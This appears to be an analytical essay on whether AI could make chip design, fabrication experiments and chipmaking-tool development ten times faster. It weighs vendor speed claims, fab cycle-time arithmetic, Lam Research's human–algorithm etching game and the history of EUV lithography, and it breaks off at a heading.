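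They also mention that a leading chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months to design. That is not a valid baseline for this result, because the core is a textbook design less than a tenth of a millimetre across, and similar ones are freely available online. No fab could manufacture the core as laid out, because the layout is for a model of a 7-nanometre process that universities use for teaching and research.

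*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a harder task completed by the next version of the agent. In about 80 hours, it designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a way to compress the data a language model keeps in memory while it writes. Google announced TurboQuant in March 2026, and the agent had finished the design by early May. Verkor knew of no existing TurboQuant hardware that the agent could have copied. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and fits on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. This is the strongest published result with enough detail to judge, although it comes from the company that sells the system. Verkor had too few servers for thorough tests, so its simulations of a complete language model covered only 64 tokens (pieces of words), far fewer than the model would handle in use.

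Since then, researchers have moved on to out-of-order cores, which rearrange instructions to save time and are the more complicated kind in modern computers. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) is about improving such a core autonomously. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote the logic and ran 115 simulations and 40 FPGA layouts. A human set the goals, proposed directions such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop.

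### What the design software companies claim

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the chip design software market, and all three now sell AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collected their speed claims and found that every figure came from a vendor or one of its customers. Many of the figures are qualified with phrases such as "up to", and the baselines differ.

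| Company | Claimed gain | Task | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Over 40 times: five weeks to under a day | One verification loop | Not stated; the user was Nvidia |
| Synopsys | Up to 50 times | Reaching verified logic code, compared with its own software without agents | Synopsys |
| Synopsys | 2 times, and up to 5 in some cases | Specification to verified logic code, compared with a team's work over four to six months | Synopsys |
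| Altera | About 10 times "in some areas" | Verification effort | Altera, quoted by Cadence |
| Fujitsu | 10% to 30% | Writing logic code | Fujitsu, quoted by Synopsys |
| Empyrean | Four weeks to one | One layout task | Empyrean's chairman |

The gains shrink as the task gets larger. Synopsys claims a 50-fold gain over its own older software but usually only a twofold gain compared with months of work by a team. The twofold figure is a better guide to how long a project will take. The customer figures are no more independent than the others, because companies that sell the software chose to publish them. Altera says verification became ten times easier "in some areas" but doesn't specify how much of its verification that covers.

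Most claims of large speedups concern logic code and verification, where an agent can run a test and get a clear pass or fail. Layout is harder. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some layout tools run for days or weeks, and an agent that waits hours or days for each result can't try many ideas. A good layout also trades speed against power and area, so there is often no single right answer.

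Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of survey respondents used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across the whole process. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI. First-silicon success fell to 5% in the same survey. Chips were also becoming more complicated, so the fall doesn't mean AI made them worse, but any benefit from AI has been too small to stop it.

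### Why a faster task may not mean a faster project

Suppose a design project takes 100 weeks, divided as in the survey, with 49 weeks for verification and 51 for everything else. If AI makes verification ten times faster, the project still takes 56 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes only debugging ten times faster, which is about 23 of those weeks, the project takes 79 weeks. The real saving could be smaller, because other work goes on during verification and may be what delays the project.

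A team can also use the time it saves to run more tests, explore more architectures or design a more ambitious chip. The chip may then be better, but it won't arrive sooner. Borivoje Nikolić, one of ArchAgent's developers, told Tom's Hardware that he expects engineers to use the freed capacity to explore designs they would not have attempted before.

After tape-out, faster design software does little to shorten the wait for masks, fabrication, packaging and testing, which took about a year for Rubin. If designers at the hypothetical company worked twice as fast, in line with Synopsys's usual claim, each generation would take 18 months instead of 24.

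Many chips also have to go through this stage more than once. When engineers find a serious fault in first silicon, they correct the design, order new masks and wait for the fab to process more wafers. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip costs more than $30 million. Most respondents in the Siemens survey needed several versions before production. AI could therefore save more time by finding faults before tape-out than by reaching tape-out sooner, because each version avoided saves a full round of fabrication. A rise in first-silicon success would show that AI was preventing these extra versions.

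A few improvements don't need a new chip. Gupta and colleagues had ArchAgent adjust 13 settings in its SPEC policy to suit each program. In less than eight days, this raised the policy's lead over the previous best from 0.9% to 2.4%. Chipmakers could do the same on chips already in data centres if they had left such settings adjustable. But a few per cent is tiny compared with the 23-fold gain that a tenfold speed-up needs.

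### How much progress comes from design?

A single Nvidia GPU became about a thousand times faster at running AI models in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022. In a talk at the 2023 Hot Chips conference, Dally attributed the gain to four sources.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 4.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
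| Newer fabrication processes | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Skipping some multiplications by zero | 2 | 1.0 |

By this count, design contributed almost nine of the ten doublings. The thousandfold gain is per chip, though, and the H100 costs far more than the K20X did, so performance per dollar rose much less. The last doubling also applies only to models whose zeros fall in a suitable pattern.

Dally's breakdown probably understates fabrication's contribution. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times the K20X's 7.1 billion, and the increase came mostly from newer processes. Much of the added arithmetic would not have fit on the chip without the extra transistors. Attributing the whole increase to fabrication raises its share from 1.3 doublings to 3.5 and lowers design's share to 6.5. This overstates fabrication's share, because some of the increase came from making the H100 a larger chip.

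Shorter number formats account for four of design's doublings. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs roughly one-sixteenth the area of one that multiplies 32-bit numbers, so going from 32 bits to 8 allowed about 16 times as many multiplications in the same area. This source of gains is now nearly used up. Epoch AI's price-performance measure adjusts for the length of the numbers, so it would count the 16-fold gain as only fourfold.

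Suppose gains from shorter formats end, fabrication improves at its old pace and every other design gain comes ten times as fast. With Dally's breakdown, chip performance would then improve roughly 4.8 times as fast as it did in that decade, or roughly 2.9 times as fast if fabrication gets credit for all the extra transistors. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume new designs reach customers without delay and good ideas don't run out faster.

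## Why do fabrication experiments take so long, and can they be shortened?

Faster chip design alone would leave hardware research well short of a tenfold speed-up, so fabrication research has to get faster too. Its experiments are run on silicon wafers, and an engineer who changes one etching step may not know whether the change helped until the wafer has gone through all the later steps, which can take months. Fabrication research therefore advances in learning cycles, in which a team changes the process, runs wafers, measures them and decides what to change next.

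### From first transistor to finished process

Engineers start developing a new process node by building test structures, such as single transistors, long chains of contacts and small patches of memory. Each isolates one feature so that they can measure it electrically. To get answers quickly, they use short loops, which take a wafer through only the steps under study. For example, a team can test whether a new metal fills narrow trenches by etching trenches into a blank wafer, filling them and cutting the wafer open, without building any transistors.

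Once the separate parts work, the team runs wafers through the whole sequence to make a test chip. The chip usually contains a large memory array, because engineers can use the address of a failed memory cell to know where to look for the defect. The first full runs may produce no working chips. To raise the yield, the team finds the most common cause of failure, removes it and goes on to the next. Each step has to be almost perfect because there are so many. If a process has 1,000 steps and each ruins 0.1% of the chips, only 37% survive, compared with 90% if each step ruins 0.01%.

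*Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum, puts the time from tape-out to commercial yield at three to six months on older nodes and about a year on advanced ones.

The process also has to pass reliability tests. In a standard test from the industry body JEDEC, 77 chips from each of three production lots run for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and none may fail. The test takes six weeks, but the heat speeds up aging, so it is equivalent to almost nine years at 55°C under a common assumption about how failures depend on temperature (an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts).

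The Japanese start-up Rapidus shows how long the later stages can take. Its 2-nanometre process is based on one IBM announced in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, and Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany to learn it. In July 2025, Rapidus had working transistors 12 days after the first wafers entered its own fab, Converge Digest (2025) reported. But it plans to start production only in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. Rapidus will spend some of the intervening two years or more installing machines, but getting the first transistors to work clearly took much less time than the later stages will.

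### Why a wafer spends months in the fab

Fabs measure production time in days per mask layer, where a layer is one round of printing and the steps that go with it. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 article in Semiconductor Engineering, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer and 0.8 days for the best fabs. A 28-nanometre chip had 40 to 50 layers, and the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres, so the shortest realistic run was getting longer with each node.

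EUV lithography has since removed some layers, because it can print in one pass what took older machines several. A director at ASML expected it to save at least a month at 7 nanometres. Runs still take 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, which can have up to 1,400 steps, according to 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted by the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. SEMI, another trade association, assumes four months for a very large fab. Three months is therefore a fair average for the industry but too short for an ordinary run on a leading node. Packaging and final tests can add four to eight weeks, according to the trade association ECIA, though process engineers can measure much of what they need on the bare wafer.

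Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for machines. The machines are so expensive that fabs keep them busy almost constantly. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007), part of an industry roadmap, set a target of 92% use for the machines that limit a fab's output. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where work arrives at random, the average wait is:

waiting time = processing time × u/(1 − u)

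Here u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 50%, a wafer waits as long as its processing takes. At 92%, it waits 11.5 times as long. Real fabs do better because they schedule the work and have several machines of each kind. The roadmap's target for ordinary lots was a total time of 3.1 times the processing time. (A lot is a group of wafers, usually 25, that travel through the fab together.)

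Urgent lots can jump the queue. The table applies the roadmap's 2007 targets to a process with 80 layers.

| Type of lot | Days per layer | Days for 80 layers | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 25 wafers | 1.5 | 120 | 3 |
| Ordinary, 12 wafers | 1.0 | 80 | 4.6 |
| Hot lot, 25 wafers | 0.55 | 44 | 8 |
| Super-hot lot | 0.32 | 26 | 14 |

These were targets, and a more recent account is less favourable. In *Durations of process steps*, a discussion on the SemiWiki forum, an anonymous participant describes a top-priority lot that took about two months on a 5-nanometre line. Every other lot had to wait for it, which slowed the whole line. Another participant says that urgent lots are often engineering wafers. If so, development teams already use priority processing, and the industry's recent pace of progress already reflects most of what they can gain from it.

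### The arithmetic of learning cycles

A team that waits for the result of each three-month run before starting the next gets about four learning cycles a year, or 40 in ten years. To fit 40 into one year, it would need runs of about nine days. A team that already has two-month priority runs would need six-day runs for the same tenfold speedup. Instead of shortening its runs, a team could learn ten times as much from each one, or get most of its answers from partial runs and simulation and use full runs only to confirm them.

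### Could a full run take nine days?

Finishing 80 layers in nine days allows 2.7 hours per layer. The 2007 targets imply 11 to 12 hours of processing per layer for an ordinary lot, so removing every queue wouldn't be enough. Much of that time comes from moving wafers in groups. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a printing machine may need only a minute per wafer, but the lot can take 45 minutes because no wafer leaves until all have finished. Smaller lots reduce this time, as do machines that process wafers one at a time instead of in large batches.

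Rapidus has built its fab around this idea. A company presentation by Ishimaru shows single-wafer processing and smaller lots cutting cycle time by 40% to 60% in simulation, and cites a conference paper from 2000. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises 50 days for an ordinary run, compared with a typical 120, and 15 days for an urgent one. If Rapidus achieves 15 days, a team could complete 24 runs a year.

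Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that single-wafer machines cost more and some process fewer wafers per hour, so production cycles could get longer. Futurum describes Rapidus's figures as targets not yet backed by data from its current testing phase. The 12-day transistor result doesn't settle whether full production cycles will be shorter, because engineers can test transistors before adding most of the wiring.

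A research fab could also speed up experiments by leaving its machines idle much of the time. According to the ASML director, a fab with very low use can avoid queues, so an experiment takes only as long as the processing itself. This would be expensive, since equipment makes up more than three-quarters of a fab's capital cost according to ITRS, but a company that valued fast experiments enough could pay for it.

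Elon Musk has promised even shorter runs. Fortune (2026) reported in March that his Terafab project, run jointly by Tesla and SpaceX, is to start with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin. Sherwood News' *Musk's Terafab might be his most technically difficult challenge yet* quotes his plan to make a mask, make and test the chip, then make another mask, all in one building. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk Unveils $20B Terafab Chip Factory in Austin*, he said the research fab could turn around a new chip version in less than a week.

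For a chip with 80 layers, a week leaves about two hours per layer, far less than anything Rapidus promises. Musk's figure is more believable for simple chips, or for changes to the last wiring layers on partly finished wafers. But even the latter can be slow. The chipmaker Pericom, which kept such wafers in stock, said in 2013 that it needed at least five weeks to complete products from them. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) notes that Musk has no background in chip production and a history of over-promising. In August, *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) still described a planned factory, at a cost of $16.8 billion.

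Making masks on site would address a real delay, though. Mask makers expected to take 9.5 days to produce and ship a mask for 10- or 7-nanometre chips, according to a survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering. An experiment that needs a new mask could therefore miss the nine-day target before its wafer entered the fab. Newer machines write a mask with many electron beams at once, which cuts the writing time from 30 hours to 10. Many process experiments change only a temperature or a gas flow and can reuse old masks.

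Shibo Chen, an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (2026) that the whole chip development cycle could fall to a third of its present length, and that many advanced chips will take six to nine months. He writes that the turnaround for test chips is starting to move from months towards days. He gives no data, and his examples mostly concern design problems and validation. Even if he is right, development would speed up threefold rather than tenfold.

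### Better-chosen experiments

A team can also try to learn more from each run. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching and deposition machines, measured how much algorithms might help. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), they had engineers and algorithms compete to develop the same process in a simulator.

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Players chose a recipe by setting 11 controls, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. The simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole in cross-section. A recipe succeeded if all six measurements met the target. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of succeeding. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and the measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for machine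 time. The player who found a successful recipe at the lowest total cost won.

The participants were three senior and three junior process engineers, all with doctorates, and three people with no relevant experience. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. All the engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to get every measurement right at the same time.

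Kanarik and colleagues tested three kinds of Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model built from the results so far to pick the next recipe. Each algorithm made 100 attempts, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. Most attempts ended when their cost reached the engineer's $105,000, but one that the team let continue needed $739,000.

The algorithms did much better when they took over from the engineer partway. They received the engineer's results up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range of settings the engineer had chosen. At the earliest handover, the combination still cost more than the engineer alone in most attempts. At the middle handover, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, half the engineer's. Later handovers raised the cost again, because the engineer's fine-tuning was expensive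 and gave the algorithm little help.

The combined method halved the cost, from $105,000 to $52,000, but may not have halved the time. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tested one. At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 21 batches and $52,000 pays for about 10. At one recipe per batch, $52,000 pays for 26. The combined method falls somewhere between 10 and 26, so the number of batches run one after another, which matters most for a tenfold speed-up, may hardly have fallen.

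The game also covered only one of the hundreds of steps in a process, and it left out most of the variation between real wafers and machines. The abstract of a 2024 talk by Richard Gottscho of Lam, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulator as useful but "not precisely predictive". Lam said it was applying the lessons to its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023).

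The algorithms in the game wasted so many early tests because they started with no knowledge of chemistry. A current language model has learned from textbooks and research papers on plasmas, so it could probably take over earlier. Kanarik and colleagues expected that built-in knowledge would allow this, but that fine-tuning would always need new data from close to the target, where small interactions between settings matter most. Such data are scarce because each new stack of films behaves differently, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* explains.

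Some laboratories are now self-driving, meaning that software chooses each experiment using earlier results and machines carry it out. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, published in August 2026, describes such a system for growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The system adjusted four settings to reduce disorder in the film, and the results also revealed a general rule for finding good settings. A human who followed that rule, without any optimization software, nearly matched the system's best film after 58 runs. Such a rule is more useful than a single good recipe because engineers can reuse it. However, the system could evaluate each film as soon as it was finished, whereas a film in a chip must also survive the later fabrication steps.

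Rapidus wants to apply similar methods in a working fab by feeding data from every wafer into AI models. When a machine processes wafers one at a time, engineers can adjust its settings after each wafer instead of after a whole batch. Futurum reports that Rapidus hopes to reach a commercial yield in three to six months instead of about a year, which would be two to four times faster.

### More wafers at once

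A team with enough wafers could test many recipes side by side instead of one after another. In Lam's game, for example, a single batch of about 100,000 random recipes would have a 95% chance of containing a winner. This would take one round instead of 21, but it would cost about $100 million instead of $105,000.

Spending about 950 times as much in one twenty-first of the time means spending 20,000 times as fast. A 21-fold speedup at that rate of spending implies a parallelization penalty, λ, of about 0.3, close to the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish. But random testing is the crudest method, and knowledge makes parallel work much cheaper. Within the engineer's narrower range, each recipe had a 0.27% chance of success, so about 1,100 recipes would be enough, at a total cost of $1.1 million. That raises λ to almost 0.6, though it leaves out the cost of finding the range.

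Each wafer costs far more in experiments that need a full run. Futurum puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so 1,100 of them would cost $22 million to $33 million. A large chipmaker could afford that for an important problem, but it couldn't test every combination of settings across hundreds of steps, and it would still have to wait for the first round's results before using them to plan a second.

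### Partial runs and simulation

Short loops can already meet the nine-day target, since five layers at 1.5 days each take about a week. But a short loop is fast because it leaves out other steps, so only a full run can confirm that the whole sequence works. Some problems appear only when all the steps are combined. For example, heat from a later step can move atoms that an earlier step put in place, and a slightly uneven layer can put the next pattern out of focus.

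A simulator could predict some of these interactions, but engineers need experimental data to calibrate it. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted theirs until it reproduced the trends in existing experiments. Few such experiments exist for a new material or transistor shape. The chemistry inside the machines is also too complicated to calculate from first principles as accurately as engineers need.

Engineers also need large numbers of wafers to find the rarest defects. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. If every defective transistor ruined the chip and defects occurred at random, a 50% yield would require no more than about one defect per 115 billion transistors. A test structure with a million transistors would have such a defect in only about one of every 115,000 copies. Real chips have spare parts and can tolerate some defects, but not enough to remove the need for many wafers. A simulator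 can reproduce a rare defect only if its developers already know what causes it.

Light-sensitive coatings for EUV lithography combine several of these difficulties. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review from July 2026, discusses disturbances from multiple steps and slow drift in production. It proposes an AI system that would detect the drift and correct the settings, together with better physical knowledge to reduce trial and error. IRDS's *Lithography and Patterning* (2023), an industry roadmap, listed random printing defects and computational lithography among the areas that needed improvement before fabs could use the next generation of EUV machines in production.

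Simulation can replace some wafers. A test in Lam's simulator took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, while a real one cost more than a thousand dollars. Machine learning can make such tools faster. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a review from February 2026, lists models that learn from physics simulators to predict how a device will behave. Some choose which simulations to run next, and one speeds up simulation of circuits that use a new device.

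Computational lithography shows how large the gain can be when the physics is well understood. Light blurs fine patterns, so software must calculate a distorted mask that will print the right shape. Nvidia announced in 2023 that its cuLitho software could cut this calculation from two weeks to one night for a single mask, and TSMC has since adopted it. The software shortens mask preparation but not the time a wafer spends in the fab.

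Accurate simulation could save the most time by letting a team combine many changes in one full run. If 20 changes each have an independent 95% chance of behaving as the simulator predicts, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. At 99% each, it rises to 82%. With a less accurate simulator, the team would often get an unexpected result and have trouble finding which of the 20 changes caused it.

### Combining the gains

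The speedups from shorter runs and better-chosen experiments multiply. In a hypothetical example, a process needs 12 full runs in sequence and then a 1,000-hour (42-day) stress test, and AI does the analysis between runs instantly.

| Conditions | Days per run | Runs | Total days, with stress test | Speed-up over priority lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority lots today, by the forum account | 60 | 12 | 762 | 1 |
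| Rapidus's promised urgent lots | 15 | 12 | 222 | 3.4 times |
| The same, with half as many runs | 15 | 6 | 132 | 5.8 times |
| Nine-day runs, with half as many | 9 | 6 | 96 | 7.9 times |

A tenfold speed-up would leave 76 days for everything. The stress test would take 42 of them, so only two 15-day runs would fit in the rest.

Engineers could shorten the stress test by running it hotter. Under the same assumption about temperature as before, a tenfold shorter test would need about 176°C instead of 125°C. At that temperature, the packaging may fail in ways it never would in normal use, and some kinds of wear don't follow the assumed temperature rule. A team could also start the stress test on early wafers while still improving the process. If the test overlapped completely with development, the speed-up would be 8 times with six 15-day runs and 13 times with six nine-day runs. But if the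 team then changed a step that affects ageing, it would have to repeat the test.

The last two rows also assume that AI can halve the number of full runs. The closest evidence comes from Lam's game, where the combined method halved the cost of tuning a single simulated step.

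## How long does it take to build and install new chipmaking tools?

A fab can only run experiments that its machines can carry out. Some improvements, such as printing much finer patterns, have had to wait for machines that nobody had built yet, and those waits lasted far longer than any wafer run. In the best-documented case, EUV lithography, it took 34 years to go from the first printed pattern to a product people could buy.

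### EUV lithography from 1985 to 2019

Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. When ASML was founded in 1984, chipmakers printed with visible light at 436 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, produced the first pattern of lines with such light in 1985. Kinoshita (2005) recalls that when he presented the result the next year, people took it for "a big fish story". His resolution was only 4 micrometres, but by 1990 researchers at AT&T had printed patterns down to 50 nanometres, according to *EUV Lithography*. That was far finer than any chip of the time needed. According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), US government reviewers had already rejected a proposal from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, partly because they thought silicon chips would never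 need features as small as 100 nanometres.

Industry took over in 1997, when Intel and other companies formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for the work at American national laboratories. ASML started its own programme the same year and joined the consortium in 1999. The table divides the history into four stages and shows how long each would last at ten times the speed.

| Stage | Dates | Length | A tenth of that |
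|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on printing with EUV light | 1985–1997 | 12 years | 14 months |
| Consortia develop the parts; ASML ships its first prototypes | 1997–2006 | 9 years | 11 months |
| Prototypes lead to a first pre-production machine at Samsung | 2006–2010 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Chipmakers and ASML make the machines productive enough to sell chips | 2010–2019 | 9 years | 11 months |

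The dates come from VerWey, from Kinoshita and from Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), ASML's own account. The first products were two Samsung phones. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, had expected volume production in 2006. In 2019 he told a workshop that it was 13 years late.

### What caused the delay

The physics took relatively little time. Glass lenses absorb EUV light, so Kinoshita needed a new kind of mirror, made of many thin layers, before he could start. He learned of the mirrors from a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. Within about five years of his first pattern, researchers had shown that EUV light could print features small enough for chips that were still decades away. But the same physics made the machine hard to build. Air also absorbs EUV light, so the whole process has to run in a vacuum, and engineers had to find materials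 that didn't give off gas and contaminate the mirrors.

The hardest engineering problem was the light source. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each one twice, to turn them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A weak source slows the machine down, which makes the chips more expensive. The American company Cymer offered an unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and first showed how to reach 250 watts in 2014, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*. At 250 watts a machine could print 125 wafers an hour, enough for volume production. Benschop told Hofman that customers had publicly compared ASML's promises for the source with its results, and that the results fell far short.

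Suppliers also caused delays. VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and that some 5,000 suppliers provide the rest. Chipmakers also needed defect-free masks, new light-sensitive coatings and new inspection equipment. In the mid-2000s, the industry still listed several of these as unsolved problems. Improvements in one often changed what engineers needed from another, and Benschop describes the work as a constant exchange of data between them. Once the machines were in their fabs, chipmakers still took one or two process nodes to learn how to use them.

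Money ran short several times. The American Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s, and Intel and its partners replaced the funding with $250 million. Chip sales fell by 32% in the slump of 2001, which cut research budgets across the industry. In 2012 ASML needed cash again, and Intel committed $4 billion, with $1 billion each from Samsung and TSMC. By then the expected price of one machine had risen from $15–20 million to $120 million, and Nikon, the last competitor, had given up.

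The industry was also in less of a hurry than the early roadmaps suggest. Engineers kept finding ways to print finer patterns with the older deep-ultraviolet machines, which VerWey says made EUV less urgent. Not everyone expected EUV to win, either. In 1997 an American task force ranked it last among four candidates to replace the older machines. Canon worked on X-ray printing until 2001 and Nikon on electron beams until 2005, but neither method went into volume production.

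These causes overlap, so we can't say how many years each added. Several no longer applied after 2012, when the physics was known, the three largest chipmakers wanted the machines, and ASML had billions to spend, but the first products were still seven years away. AI could have proposed better source designs, but ASML and Cymer would still have had to build each design and run it at full power.

The last row of the table shows how hard a tenfold speed-up would be for a new kind of machine. ASML shipped a pre-production model in 2010 and an improved production model in 2013, and kept improving the machines after that. A Samsung engineer, whose estimate is discussed below, puts the time to build and install a single EUV machine now at seven to nine months. An 11-month schedule would leave time for one generation of machines and almost no time to learn from it.

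### New transistors

Changes to the transistor have also taken a long time to reach production, even when they could use existing lithography machines. Older transistors were flat, with a gate on top to switch the current on and off. In a FinFET, the current flows through an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which reduces leakage further. The stacked version, called a CFET, saves area by placing the two types of transistor that a logic circuit needs one on top of the other.

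| Transistor | Early demonstration | Later demonstration closer to production | First production |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET | Hitachi, 1989 | University of California, Berkeley, 1998 | Intel, 2011 |
| Gate-all-around | Toshiba, 1988 | IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, 2017 | Samsung, 2022 |
| Stacked (CFET) | Intel, 2020 | Intel, Samsung and TSMC, 2023 | None yet; imec's roadmap has it in the early 2030s |

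FinFETs took 22 years to get from the earliest demonstration to production, and gate-all-around transistors took 34. These figures exaggerate how long the work takes, because flat transistors were good enough for most of that time and nobody had a reason to pay for a replacement. Gate-all-around transistors reached production five years after the industrial demonstration of 2017, which is closer to the time the industry needs when it wants a new transistor. A tenfold speed-up would have to reduce those five years to six months. At two months per priority wafer run, that is enough time for only three full runs in sequence.

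### Pilot lines and the newest machines

A pilot line is a research fab with the same kinds of machines as a production fab. Few companies can afford one for early research, so they often share one. The two best-known shared sites are imec in Leuven, Belgium, and the Albany NanoTech complex in New York State. Each received one of ASML's two EUV prototypes in 2006. Researchers in Albany used theirs to make the first full-size EUV test chips in 2008, two years before any chipmaker had an EUV machine.

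Both sites are still expanding. The European Union, governments and companies are funding a €2.5 billion pilot line at imec for processes beyond 2 nanometres. In 2023, New York State and companies including IBM and Micron announced a $10 billion plan for a centre in Albany built around High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of machine. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles from which the optics can collect light. ASML raised it from 0.33 to 0.55, so the machine can print details about 40% smaller.

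A High-NA machine costs about €350 million. For comparison, ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about €240 million (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Intel took the first High-NA machine at the end of 2023, and Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have since received their own. Companies without one could use a prototype at a laboratory that ASML and imec opened in the Netherlands in 2024.

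High-NA machines took about two and a half years to go from first shipment to first product, compared with nine years for the original EUV machines. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA machines in volume for some of its Panther Lake processors. One reason for the shorter time is that High-NA uses the same kind of light as the earlier machines, so chipmakers could keep much of what they had learned about sources, masks and coatings.

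The comparison makes High-NA's introduction look somewhat faster than it was. Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV machines, so the Panther Lake chips don't depend on the new one. Intel's first process designed to use High-NA is due in 2028. Samsung plans to use it for memory the same year, and TSMC only by 2030 or 2031, Tom's Hardware reports. Development also began years before the first delivery, and ASML agreed in 2016 to help pay for the larger optics at Zeiss, its German supplier. In 2022 Hofman expected volume production in 2025, so even this fast introduction came about a year late.

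In 2023 Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking machines, announced an investment of up to $4 billion in its EPIC centre in Silicon Valley. It said the centre would cut the time from concept to commercial use by several years. Chipmakers usually receive a new machine only after its maker has finished developing it. At EPIC they get their own space, where they can test unfinished machines months or years earlier than in their own fabs.

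Working in parallel like this is a sensible way to save time, and it addresses the back-and-forth between machine, mask and material that slowed EUV. But Applied Materials, which sells the machines, made the promise before the centre existed. If going from concept to product takes ten years and EPIC saves three, development becomes about 1.4 times as fast.

### From order to working machine

Once a new type of machine works, its maker still has to build enough of them. ASML shipped 44 ordinary EUV machines in 2025. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 in 2026 and planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027. It is looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring capacity to roughly 110 machines a year, by Tom's Hardware's calculation. In October, ASML said that even this would not satisfy demand.

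In April ASML planned for at least 80 machines in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and three months later it planned for about 85. Managers told analysts that the expansion needed no new clean rooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Increasing suppliers' output is harder. Hofman wrote in 2022 that ASML wanted to go from 40 machines a year to about 60, and that the main difficulty was getting suppliers to keep up. ASML will pass 60 only this year, though weaker demand in between may explain some of the delay.

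Most of the orders ASML received in the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*, and some customers are now asking about 2030. Part of the wait is time in a queue rather than construction time, and part is the customers' choice, because their clean rooms have to be ready first. A finished machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

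Upgrading machines already in fabs is much quicker than building and installing new ones. ASML (2026) reported that service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. Some upgrades let a machine print more wafers an hour, which makes each chip a little cheaper without any new construction. These gains in speed are modest, however. ASML's next EUV model will print 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and a 1,000-watt source the company has already demonstrated should raise that to about 330 by 2031, an overall increase of about 7.5% a year over five years.

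### A Samsung engineer's estimate

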